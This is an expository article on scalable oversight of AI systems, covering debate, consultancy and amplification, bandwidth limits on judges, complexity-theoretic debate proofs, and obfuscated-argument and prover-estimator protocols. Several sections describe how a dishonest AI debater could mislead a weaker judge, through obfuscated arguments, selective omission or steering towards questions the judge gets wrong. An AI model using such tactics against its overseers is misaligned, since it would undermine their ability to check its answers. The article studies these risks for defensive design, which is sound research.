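# Bandwidth limits of natural-language channels in AI debate and oversight

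## What passes between an AI system and the person judging it

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that deals with supervising AI systems on tasks the supervisor could not do or check unaided. In most of its methods, a capable system writes something, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, reads it and decides whether to accept it. How well this works depends partly on how much text there is, who chose its contents, and what the reader can do with it.

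To train an AI system, developers need a signal that marks some behaviour as better than other behaviour. In Go, the rules supply that signal, but for most useful work a person has to supply it by demonstrating the task or grading the result. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, point out that some work is "beyond human scale", so people can neither demonstrate it nor grade it. For example, nobody can take in everything that happens on a large computer network well enough to grade an agent that manages its security. Developers could wait some years and look at the outcome, but a system learns very slowly from such feedback. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) adds that human labels are expensive and labels from other models can be brittle.

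A judge often can't tell whether an answer is good by looking at the answer alone. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, illustrate this with AlphaZero, a program that plays Go far better than people do. If AlphaZero proposes a move, only a player about as strong can tell whether the move is good. But if a second copy of the program replies and the two play to the end, a novice can see who won by counting the score. They propose doing the same with sentences in place of moves.

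### Debate, consultancy and amplification

In debate, two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Because only one side can win, each side gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

Irving and colleagues give the example of two debaters, Alice and Bob, who are asked where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has no reply that would change the judge's mind, and resigns.

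The judge has heard nothing about beaches, Alaskan summers or Hawaii because a debate, by design, follows only one path through the enormous tree of points and counterpoints that makes up the full case for an answer. If both debaters are strong, each steers towards the other's weakest point, so the result of that one path is evidence about the whole tree. In theory, with perfect play and a fast algorithm in place of the human judge, debate can settle much harder questions than a judge could settle by checking single answers. The scheme depends on the empirical claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

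In the original debate game, neither debater has to lie, and both may give the same answer. Experimenters usually assign the answers instead, so one debater always argues for a false one.

In consultancy, a single expert, the consultant, argues for one of two answers without an opponent while the judge asks questions. The consultant's answer is right half of the time. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced this method as a baseline in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They intended it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to produce what they rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true from false, the model learns to sound truthful. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less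 accurate as a result. Kenton, Goodman and Shah (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also compare debate and consultancy with direct question-answering, where the judge answers alone, which shows whether the exchange helped at all.

Amplification divides a hard question between a person and copies of a model. The person asks a copy a smaller question that would help, reads the reply, asks another, and finally combines the replies into an answer. The model is then trained to reproduce these answers, and the improved model serves as the assistant in the next round. If a question breaks into pieces that depend on isolated facts, no one has to see everything. For example, a person asked for the largest risks in a hundred-page design document could read small parts of it and delegate the rest. A stricter version, the low-bandwidth overseer, allows the person only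 very short messages from a fixed, finite set. Christiano and colleagues tried amplification on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. A hand-written program split the problems, so the results don't show whether people can split messy real questions this way.

Debate and amplification also differ in how far they must break a question down. To find the best of a thousand holiday destinations by comparing them in pairs, amplification needs about ten levels of subquestions. A debate needs only two statements if the judge can rank any pair, because Alice names a destination and Bob wins if he can name a better one.

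### Message limit, sender's selection and judge's capacity

Text can let the judge down in three separate ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

The message limit is the cap on how much text, or how many facts, can reach the judge. Suppose no expedited passport service exists, so Alaska really is the better choice. A debate capped at two statements stops at "Alaska" and "Bali", and the judge picks Bali, even though neither debater has cheated and the judge has understood every word. Irving and colleagues measured the effect of such a limit by training a program to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when shown six random pixels and 48.2% when shown four. Since nobody chose the pixels, the drop came from having fewer of them. Choosing the pixels well made up for much of the shortage. When an honest and a lying debater took turns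 picking them, and the liar had to name its false digit in advance, the program was right 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four.

Sender's selection is the freedom to choose what to say and what to leave out. If Bob argued for Bali as a consultant in the holiday example, with no Alice to oppose him and no length limit, he could describe the beaches and the weather truthfully without ever mentioning passports. Raising the word count does not help, because Bob decides how to use it. Something similar happened in experiments by Michael and colleagues, where human consultants could write 1,500 characters a turn, twice a debater's allowance, and the judge could ask for more rounds. Even so, 52% of the judges' errors came from consultants obscuring the relevant evidence.

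The judge's capacity is how much the judge can read, understand and check in the time available. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long. Alice says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob says that the lemma follows trivially from an earlier theorem. Both statements are short and complete, but the judge does not know what the words mean. Irving and colleagues hope the debaters can narrow the dispute to one logical step that a layperson can verify, though they concede that this will leave readers uneasy. A debate can also be too long for a judge who could check each statement individually, for instance if it has 100 statements and the judge can follow only three at a time.

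Judges also make mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) accounts for this in its guarantees by using separate error rates for how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. A better check would lower the first rate, but lowering the second requires a simpler check or a more careful judge.

Experimenters often set the message limit with the judge's capacity in mind. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) told their debaters to stay within 100 words a turn to hold human judges' attention. So when a short debate fails, a longer one might not have succeeded with the same judge either.

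### What 600 words can carry

In the debates of Carro and colleagues, two speakers take three turns each, with at most 100 words a turn, so a debate has at most 600 words. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies and put the average silent reading rate for English non-fiction at 238 words a minute, with most adults between 175 and 300. A 600-word debate therefore takes about two and a half minutes to read, or between two and three and a half for most adults, not counting any time spent checking it.

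In information theory, a bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. A channel's capacity is the most information it can carry reliably under the best possible coding. A channel that passes 3,600 characters, each one of 26 letters or a space, has a capacity of about 17,100 bits, because a choice among 27 equally likely symbols carries about 4.75 bits.

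English uses only a fraction of this because much of it is predictable. The standard estimate comes from Shannon's 1951 paper *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, in which people guessed a passage letter by letter. In one typical run, the guesser got 79 of 102 symbols right on the first try. A letter the reader could have predicted conveys little information, so Shannon could use the pattern of guesses to estimate the entropy of English, the average number of bits per letter under the most efficient coding. With 100 letters of context, he put it between 0.6 and 1.3 bits, or roughly one.

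Language models, which predict the next piece of text, give similar figures. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, used such a model to measure 925 short stories and got a result that works out to 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, also got an estimate within Shannon's bounds with 100 characters of context. Their estimate kept falling as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, so one bit per character is probably slightly too high for a text as long as a debate.

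At six characters per word, counting the space, 600 words is 3,600 characters, or roughly 3,600 bits at one bit per character. Shannon's bounds give a range of about 2,200 to 4,700 bits.

This is a limit on what the debaters send. What the judge learns about the question is another quantity, mutual information: the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For the right answer $X$ and the text $Y$ it is

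$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

where $p(x,y)$ is the probability of that answer and that text occurring together. If the debaters would write the same things whichever answer was right, then $p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y)$, every logarithm is zero, and the text says nothing about the answer at any length.

A question with two equally likely answers contains only one bit of uncertainty, so 3,600 bits is far more than is needed to state the answer. One word would be enough if the judge could trust the writer. The other 599 words are there because the judge can't, and most of their bits encode wording, style and facts that don't bear on the verdict. By the same formula, if a judge is right three times in four, with errors spread evenly over the two answers, the verdict carries about 0.19 bits of information about the correct answer.

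Michael and colleagues scored their judges in just these units. A judge's score was

$$S=\log_2 p-0.05\,t$$

with $p$ the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and $t$ the number of times the judge had prolonged the debate. A judge who ends at 50% loses a full bit and one who ends at 80% loses about a third of one. Each extra round costs a twentieth of a bit, so it pays to continue only when the next round seems likely to teach more than that.

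Readers also differ in what they get from the same text. Carro and colleagues gave one set of debates to several AI judges. Under the same message limit, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% before reading to 90.4% after, while that of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

A few bits can also save a judge a lot of work. Identifying one flawed lemma among 10,000 takes about 13 bits, and a judge who can check that lemma doesn't have to check the rest of the proof. The bit count doesn't measure the work saved, because the judge already had the whole proof and lacked only the time to find the flaw.

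### Claims and evidence the judge can check

A judge also needs a reason to believe what is in the transcript. Irving and colleagues allow for questions too large to show to a person, such as one about an enormous photograph of the sky, by letting the debaters reveal small parts of the material. They say debate works only if what the debaters reveal "cannot be a lie". In their example, one debater says a coin landed heads and the other says tails. If nobody ever uncovers the coin, the judge learns nothing from the argument, however long it runs.

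A transcript can contain claims, which a debater asserts, and checkable evidence, which a debater can show or withhold but cannot make up. Examples of checkable evidence are a pixel of an image and a quotation that software has confirmed is in the source.

A judge may need to see very little evidence, because debaters are less likely to lie when an opponent can expose them. Irving and colleagues built a game in which two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue in words about which it is, before a judge who cannot see it. Each player may reveal one pixel in the whole game. One player, Alice, can claim that a certain pixel is green without revealing it. If that is false, her opponent, Bob, can use his one reveal to show the judge that pixel, and if he doesn't, he has in effect conceded the point. They report that lying was extremely difficult once players knew the game, but they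 had only tested it through informal play and left a proper experiment for later.

The holiday debate has no equivalent of the pixel. The claim that an expedited passport takes two weeks carries weight because Alice might contradict it or the judge might look it up. The judges in the study by Carro and colleagues were in much the same position. They read about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, and the debaters had no privileged source to quote from, so the judges had to weigh claims against other claims and against what they already believed. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, but they were still wrong on about two questions in five.

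## Proofs about how little of a debate a judge must read

In a debate, the opponent is supposed to find the flaw in an argument and point the judge to it. Several theorists have worked out how much checking this can save the judge. Their proofs replace the human judge with a simple program, or treat human judgement as a black box that returns yes or no. The early proofs also assume that the debaters never miss a mistake, and much of the later work is aimed at removing that assumption.

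### One path through a tree of arguments

Irving and colleagues also need a rule that a debater who switches to a new argument loses. Otherwise, the one path a debate takes through the tree of arguments would not represent the whole tree. If Alice proposes Alaska, Bob answers Bali, and Alice then says Hawaii would be better still, Bob wins because Bali was enough to defeat Alaska. People who argue to learn from each other would find this rule odd, but it suits debaters trained until they play optimally, who should have opened with their best answer.

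Under this rule Bob needs only one objection that Alice can't rebut, so he will choose his strongest. If it fails, the weaker ones would have failed too, and the judge doesn't have to hear them. This assumes that Bob can tell which objection is his strongest.

Debaters can also shorten a dispute over a thousand-step calculation, even though it has no side branches to skip. Alice states the intermediate result after step 500, and Bob says which half contains the mistake. They repeat this within that half, and ten rounds narrow the thousand steps to one.

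### What "debate decides PSPACE" means

Complexity theory sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. To apply it to debate, Irving and colleagues replace the judge with a program $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The problems such a program can solve alone form the class P. If the program only has to check a proposed solution, it can handle a larger class, NP. For example, checking a completed sudoku is much easier than solving one.

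A debate adds an opponent. When Alice makes one statement $x$ about the question $q$ and Bob makes one reply $y$, Alice can force a win exactly when

$$\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)=1$$

that is, when she has a statement that the judge accepts whatever Bob replies. Every further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues show that for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with whom perfect play leads to the right answer. Perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on turns is such a problem. So is predicting a deterministic physical simulation after exponentially many steps.

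Their example is counting the primes below $2^{100}$. Checking every number would take about $10^{30}$ tests, and the best known method still takes roughly $10^{15}$ steps. The judge can't do either, but can quickly test whether any one number is prime.

Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. The difference is the count she must defend for the upper half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half is also wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half the same way, and they continue until the range contains a single number.

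The same debate about the primes below 16 takes four rounds. There are six such primes: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice says there are seven. She correctly says that four are between 0 and 7, which commits her to three between 8 and 15, where there are only two. Bob picks the upper half. She correctly gives one prime for 8 to 11, which commits her to two between 12 and 15. Bob picks that range. She correctly gives one for 12 and 13, which commits her to one in 14 and 15. Bob picks those two numbers, Alice admits that 14 is not prime, and the judge divides 15 by 3 to show that it isn't prime either. If she had lied about one of the lower halves, Bob would have picked that half instead.

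For a range of $2^{100}$ numbers, the judge follows a hundred rounds, does some addition and subtraction, and tests one number. Bob's job is much harder because he must know the true count in every range that Alice splits. The theorem allows for this by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues therefore present such results as analogies and don't expect machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

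### Debate Query Complexity

A polynomial amount of work could still mean years of reading for a person. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) therefore count how many bits the judge must read. They write a yes-or-no question as a function $f$ that takes $n$ bits of input and returns 0 or 1. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue for 0 and 1 respectively. The judge can look up single bits of the input or the transcript, and can use the bits already seen to choose the next one. The Debate Query Complexity of $f$, or $DQC(f)$, is the smallest number of look-ups with which the judge can always reach the right verdict if the honest debater plays well. The definition does not limit how much the debaters write.

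Their main tool is cross-examination. Suppose a circuit computes $f$. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes two bits and returns one; an AND gate, for instance, returns 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. If the circuit has $s$ gates, then

$$DQC(f)\le \log_2 s+3$$

To prove this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues have Alice write down the value of every gate. Bob then names one gate. The judge reads the name, which takes $\log_2 s$ bits, and three more bits, which are Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs. Bob wins if the gate's value doesn't follow from its inputs, or if he named the final gate and Alice wrote a 1 there, since that contradicts her own answer. Otherwise Alice wins.

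If the right answer is 0, Alice can write down the true values, and Bob has no mistake to point to. If the right answer is 1, correct steps from the real input end in 1, so any list of values that ends in 0 must contain a mistake, and Bob names the gate where it occurs.

For a circuit of $2^{20}$ gates, or about a million, the judge reads only $20+3=23$ bits, but Alice writes 1,048,576 bits. Even with the best possible coding, that is about sixty times what a debate limited to 600 words, or 3,600 characters, can carry.

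Some questions need only a short debate and little reading by the judge. Suppose the million gates form a tree only 20 layers deep. Alice says that the final gate, an AND gate, is 0, and points to an input that she says is 0. That input comes from an OR gate, so if Bob disagrees, he points to one of its inputs that he says is 1. They take turns until they reach one bit of the original question. The whole debate is 20 one-bit pointers, and the judge reads those and the bit they lead to. The number of look-ups grows with the number of layers. A circuit with $n^2$ gates in $n$ layers would take $n+1$ look-ups, while cross-examination takes about $2\log_2 n$.

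The judge can't read much less than this. If each look-up may depend on the results of earlier ones, a judge who makes $\ell$ look-ups has fewer than $2^\ell$ possible places to look. When changing any one of the $n$ input bits can change the answer, as when deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones, these places must include every input bit, so $\ell$ must be greater than $\log_2 n$. Choosing the look-ups at random hardly helps, since a judge who may be wrong a third of the time still needs at least $\log_2 n-3$ of them.

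The central theorem of the paper joins this measure to the older result:

$$\mathsf{PSPACE/poly}=\{f: DQC(f)\le O(\log n)\}$$

The suffix "/poly" means that the judge may also use a crib sheet of polynomial length, the same for all questions of a given length. Whatever a debate can settle with a polynomial amount of judging, it can also settle with a number of look-ups proportional to $\log n$. The proof applies cross-examination to the judge. After the ordinary debate, Alice writes out every step of the calculation the judge would have made to reach a verdict, and Bob points to one of those steps. In the prime-counting debate, the judge would check a single step of the arithmetic without reading the hundred counts. The converse also holds, because a judge who makes so few look-ups can reach only polynomially many places in the transcript, so the debaters can drop the rest and the crib sheet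 can list everything the judge might do.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that an input of a million bits needs "only around 20 queries", however complex the problem. That figure is closer to the minimum. If the judge's calculation takes a circuit of $n^3$ gates, their theorem gives 63 queries for an input of that length, still a tiny number. Nobody knows how often a judge needs more than the minimum. A proof that some efficiently solvable problem needs $\log_2 n+6$ queries would also prove that it needs a circuit of at least $8n$ gates, which would beat the best such bound so far, about $5n$.

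As in the earlier theorem, the debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for debaters with ordinary computing limits, and whether debates between real language models come close to it.

### Obfuscated arguments

Bob can find Alice's mistake by redoing her work if she writes out a whole circuit, but he may have no practical way of finding it if she reveals only a summary and splits the summary on request.

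Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from cryptography. Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is actually the product of two secret primes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method finds them in reasonable time. Alice divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. She and Bob, the other debater, both know that she has lied about at least one range, but neither can tell which without factoring the number. Alice then splits whichever range Bob picks into smaller ranges and repeats the process.

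An obfuscated argument is a false argument made of many plausible steps, whose flaw neither the judge nor the honest debater can find in reasonable time. Suppose Alice, the dishonest debater, makes ten claims at each level of the debate, and one of them is false. If Bob, the honest debater, has to guess which one, he has a one in ten chance of being right at each level and a one in 100,000 chance of being right five levels in a row. If he guesses wrong at any level, the judge ends up checking a true claim and Alice wins.

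Neither a longer transcript nor a judge who could read all of it would help, because Bob lacks the missing knowledge too. The judge also can't simply distrust long arguments that depend on every step, since a correct proof may look the same. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that obfuscation had appeared unprompted in earlier experiments.

### Doubly-efficient debate

One remedy, from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024), is to have Alice record every step as she carries out a task. The task takes $T$ steps, some of which require a human judgement, such as whether a clause in a contract means what the client wants. Bob checks the record against his own prediction of what a person would say at each point, and names a step that he thinks is wrong. A real person then judges only that step.

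For a task that takes time $T$, an honest debater needs time proportional to $T\log T$, which is not much longer, and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the task is. A developer training a model to write contracts could therefore show a rater a few sentences and still have grounds to trust the rest.

The same work includes a version for questions on which people disagree. Suppose Alice leaves a study out of a review of research and says that three quarters of people would find a flaw in its method. If Bob objects, the judge polls human raters, and Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to three quarters. The number of judgements needed grows with $K^2$, where $K$ measures how far small shifts in people's answers can move the final result. Such shifts move an average over many answers very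 little, but if the result depends on whether the number of yes answers is odd, a single answer can change it, and no practical amount of polling would settle it.

A constant number of human answers can still be large. With $K=1$, the protocol's formula requires about 20 million to settle one objection. The formula's constants were chosen to suit the proof, and a tighter analysis might greatly reduce this number, but the current theorem doesn't show that such a debate would be practical.

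The bigger limitation is that the argument must be written out in full. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* covers only arguments that a person could have checked by reading them from start to finish. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system may have a short justification that another AI system could check, while the version a person could check is too long to produce. The debaters would then have to split the argument and follow one path through it, which brings back the problem of obfuscation.

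### Prover-estimator debate

The next protocol lets Bob say how unsure he is. Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, now gives each one a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They then split that subclaim the same way, and continue until they reach one that a person can judge. Alice earns a reward proportional to Bob's error, as long as she has the direction right. In the rounds before the human verdict, the protocol measures that error by comparing Bob's probability for a claim with the probability implied by his estimates for its parts.

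This removes most of the benefit of obfuscation. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his error is only 0.1, and if she does the same in the next round, it is about 0.01. To gain more, she would have to know which subclaim is false, and then she would be pointing to the flaw in her own argument.

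However, a dishonest Bob can still defeat an honest Alice's claim if it needs all ten subclaims to be true. He can express a small doubt about each subclaim, and the doubts together are enough to defeat the claim, even though no single estimate is far enough off to earn Alice much reward. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require her argument to be stable, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of coming out wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most $\rho\,\varepsilon$, where $\rho$ is a fixed and preferably small number. When a conclusion needs ten subclaims to hold, $\rho$ is 10.

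An unstable argument loses on average, whether it is true or false, so the protocol gives up some correct answers to keep out false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this by arguing that people should distrust any argument that combines many rough judgements and fails if one of them is slightly off. They suggest that a program that checks formal proofs could handle mathematical claims, which depend on every step.

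The guarantee is weaker than the one for doubly-efficient debate in several ways. It holds on average over many questions, so Alice may still get away with a lie on a particular one. It also ensures only that for any given strategy of Alice's, there is some good strategy for Bob. The proof finds Bob's strategy by a procedure that nobody could run, because each step needs the true answers, so training would have to find it some other way. The bound on Bob's computation also includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims in a round. With ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion. An early version of the 2025 protocol had an error in its main theorem, in the definition of stability. Three further authors found and fixed it, and the July 2026 revision contains the corrected proof.

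### Making fragile arguments lose

The same three people helped write *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), which presents a simpler protocol. It lets Bob object to the structure of an argument before he knows whether any part of it is false.

Suppose Alice says that most of the 99 papers on a topic, meaning at least 50, support some conclusion. If she names 66 papers and her majority claim is false, at most 49 of them support the conclusion, so she has lied about at least 17. Bob doesn't know which, but if he picks one of the 66 at random, the chance that she lied about it is at least $17/66$, or about one in four. If she names only 50, a single lie may be enough, and a random pick would find it one time in 50. Under this protocol, Bob can point out that her argument fails if she is wrong about any one of the 50, and she loses the debate for that reason alone.

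Li and colleagues measure this fragility by a quantity called fractional block sensitivity. Bob gives each of Alice's answers a weight $t_i$ of zero or more. In any set of answers whose reversal would overturn her conclusion, the weights must add up to at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total that meets this condition:

$$\min \sum_i t_i \quad\text{such that}\quad \sum_{i\in B} t_i\ge 1 \ \text{ for every such set } B$$

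In the example with 66 papers, a set that overturns the conclusion must include at least 17 of them, so a weight of $1/17$ on each of the 66 is enough, for a total of $66/17$, or about 3.9. In the example with 50 papers, each paper needs a weight of 1, for a total of 50. If Bob picks answers with probabilities proportional to their weights, he picks a false one with a probability of at least 1 divided by the total. This total is the same measure of stability as in prover-estimator debate, so both protocols handle the same problems.

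The rules set a limit $\rho$ on the sensitivity at every level. After the debaters have split a claim $d$ times, a person judges the subclaim they have reached. If Alice is lying, Bob follows a lie to the next level with probability at least $1/\rho$ each time, so he catches her with probability at least $1/\rho^d$. An honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses, so the judge can conclude from a single loss that she is lying. Repeating the debate on the order of $\rho^d$ times makes the risk of missing a lie small.

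If each of the 99 papers rests on 99 pieces of evidence, and each of those on 99 more, the bottom level has 970,299 items. With majorities of two thirds at every level, $\rho^d$ is $(66/17)^3$, or about 59. About 270 debates, each ending in one human judgement, would catch a lie 99% of the time. With bare majorities, $\rho^d$ would be 125,000.

On the first example, 270 is not far from the best possible. Li and colleagues prove that if every split in an argument has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$, any method that is right with probability $1-\varepsilon$ needs at least $(1-2\varepsilon)\rho^d$ judgements, or about 57 here. This holds even if the judge can see the whole tree and Bob is known to be honest. However the judge and Bob decide where to look, they would rarely check some set of bottom-level items that would overturn the conclusion, and Alice's lies might be there. The proof assumes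 that a protocol can query human judgement but can't inspect how it works. To do better, a protocol would have to use further knowledge of how people judge.

This is consistent with the 23 bits of cross-examination. In that proof, Bob went through a million gate values before he named one, but the theorem didn't count that work. Li and colleagues count every judgement that Bob or the judge consults, including Bob's own predictions of what a person would say. They note that doubly-efficient debate could reduce the real person's share to one judgement here as well, but the debaters would then have to work through all 970,299 items.

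Unlike in prover-estimator debate, the new guarantee holds for each question separately, and Bob's strategy doesn't depend on how Alice chooses to lie. Li and colleagues also describe work from July 2026 by Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi, who drop the second debater. One of their methods applies when a small fraction of wrong human answers can't change the result, so checking randomly chosen answers is enough. This method needs a complete plan of the computation in advance, whereas Alice in Li and colleagues' protocol can decide how to split each claim as she goes.

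### The judge and the questions in these proofs

The 23-bit proof assumes that the judge reads every bit correctly. If the judge independently misread each bit with 1% probability, all 23 would be right only 79% of the time. A single error in the name of the gate would send the judge to a different gate, where Alice's value may well be correct, in which case she would win with a false answer. Reading twice would catch most such errors, but not a step that the judge consistently gets wrong. In their 2024 work on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow for random disagreement between people, but leave open what happens when human judgement is mistaken on some set of questions. A dishonest debater would try to steer the debate towards those questions. Persuasive style has no effect in any of these proofs, because the judge applies a fixed rule to the bits.

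The proofs also need questions that split into pieces the judge can check separately. This can fail when a question involves chance. Suppose Alice has to simulate a hundred coin tosses and reports a hundred heads. Bob cannot point to a wrong step because no single toss looks wrong, yet the whole sequence has a probability of about one in $10^{30}$. Irving and colleagues left this problem open. In doubly-efficient debate, both debaters supply a random number for each toss and add the two, so that neither controls the result, but they then have to go through every toss.

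Evidence is harder to divide than coin tosses. Li and colleagues assume that the debaters and the judge agree beforehand on a rule that gives the right answer to a claim whenever the answers to its parts are right. "Most of the papers support it" is such a rule only if the papers deserve equal weight. If one paper reports a trial with 40,000 patients and the others report trials with 40 each, Alice and Bob can count the papers correctly and the judge can still reach the wrong conclusion. Irving and colleagues similarly thought that zooming in on one consideration works when the considerations add up, but were not sure that it works otherwise. Li and colleagues therefore require that a person can easily verify how each claim was split, so the judge still has to decide how the evidence fits together.

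## Models of argument when only a few facts can be shown

Proofs about debate restrict what the judge reads, but many let the debaters write at great length. Economists have studied judges who hear only a little, from people who have a stake in the decision and choose what to disclose. How much the judge learns depends on whether the judge can check what these people say. According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, most theories of direct communication take one of two extremes, assuming either that people can withhold information but cannot lie or that they can lie freely.

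### Cheap talk

Economists use "cheap talk" to mean claims that a speaker can make freely and nobody can check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies an expert who knows something and a listener who acts after hearing the expert's message. The two want slightly different actions.

Suppose Bob, a roofer, knows how much repair Alice's roof needs, an amount $t$ between 0 and 1. To Alice, every value is equally likely. She wants to buy exactly $t$, but Bob wants her to buy $t+b$, where $b$ is positive. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between the amount she buys and the amount that person wants her to buy. If Alice believed exact figures, Bob would add $b$ to the true amount. If she then subtracted $b$, he would add more, so she can't rely on exact figures from him.

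Bob can still be credible if his message is vague. With $b=0.1$, he can credibly tell Alice only whether the need is below or above 0.3, and she then buys the midpoint of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. If the need is exactly 0.3, Bob would like her to buy 0.4, which is halfway between the two purchases, so he doesn't care which message he sends. He prefers 0.15 when the need is below 0.3 and 0.65 when it is above, so he has no reason to lie.

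Each range has to be $4b$ longer than the one below it, which limits how many fit. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) gives the condition for $j$ ranges as

$$b<\frac{1}{2j(j-1)}$$

Bob can distinguish two ranges only if his bias is below 1/4, three only if it is below 1/12, and four only if it is below 1/24. Above 1/4, Alice learns nothing from him. Even if his wishes differ from hers by only a hundredth of the scale, he can distinguish at most seven ranges. These are best cases, because there is always an equilibrium in which the listener ignores every message, as Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) point out in a survey also called *Strategic Information Transmission*. Kono and Kandori's (2021) *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* identifies incorrect statements in the original proof and gives a correct proof of the same theorem.

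With $b=0.1$, Bob's message carries about 0.88 bits whether he sends one word or 600, so a higher message limit would not help Alice. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) uses the same ceiling to test language models as advisers. If a model's reports distinguish many more ranges than the formula allows, the model is revealing more than a self-interested adviser would.

Bob can inform Alice only because their interests partly overlap. A debater with an assigned answer, however, wants the same verdict whatever the truth is. If an uncheckable claim improved his chances, he would make it whether or not it was true, so a judge who understands this learns nothing from it. The same holds if he has an opponent who also can't prove anything.

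### Disclosure

Suppose a seller has a certificate that grades a used car from 1 to 5, and he can hide it but not forge it. A buyer who sees no certificate might assume the car is average, a 3, so sellers of 4s and 5s show their certificates. The buyer then knows that the hidden grades average 2, so sellers of 3s show theirs, and then sellers of 2s do too. Only sellers of 1s have nothing to gain by showing the grade, so the buyer can treat a missing certificate as a 1.

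The buyer has to know that a certificate exists and what the seller wants. In their 1986 paper *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts showed that competition can replace this knowledge if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Suppose a judge has heard part of the evidence and is about to choose the wrong answer. The debater opposing that answer gains by showing the rest, so the judge doesn't have to suspect anything or know what to ask for.

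This works only if that debater has the missing facts, can prove them, and has room to show them all, which a message limit prevents.

### Two arguments about five facts

Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, kept the assumption that debaters cannot lie, but allowed the judge to hear only two arguments. In one of their examples, an expert has written a report for each of the five weekdays on which of two television channels is better that day. The right answer is the channel that wins on at least three days. Alice argues for channel A and Bob for channel B. Both have read all five reports, but the judge has read none. Each debater may quote only reports that favour their own channel.

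There are 32 possible combinations of reports. If Alice could quote three reports, the judge would ask her for three and never make a mistake. If she can quote only two, the number of mistakes depends on who speaks and on the judge's decision rule.

If only Alice speaks and the judge accepts any two favourable reports, she wins wrongly in all ten combinations where exactly two reports favour her. The judge does better by requiring both reports to come from Monday to Wednesday, or both from Thursday and Friday. If three reports favour Alice, at least two must fall in the same group, so she never loses wrongly. She wins wrongly only when exactly two reports favour her and both fall in the same group, which happens in four combinations. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that four mistakes is the minimum for a single speaker.

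If Alice and Bob each quote one report at the same time, the minimum rises to five. One rule that achieves this lets Bob win only if he quotes a day next to Alice's, counting Friday as next to Monday. In ten of the combinations, Alice and Bob each have to guess what the other will quote, and the wrong side wins half the time.

If Alice goes first and Bob replies, the minimum is three. This rule achieves it:

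| Alice quotes | Bob wins only if he quotes |
|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

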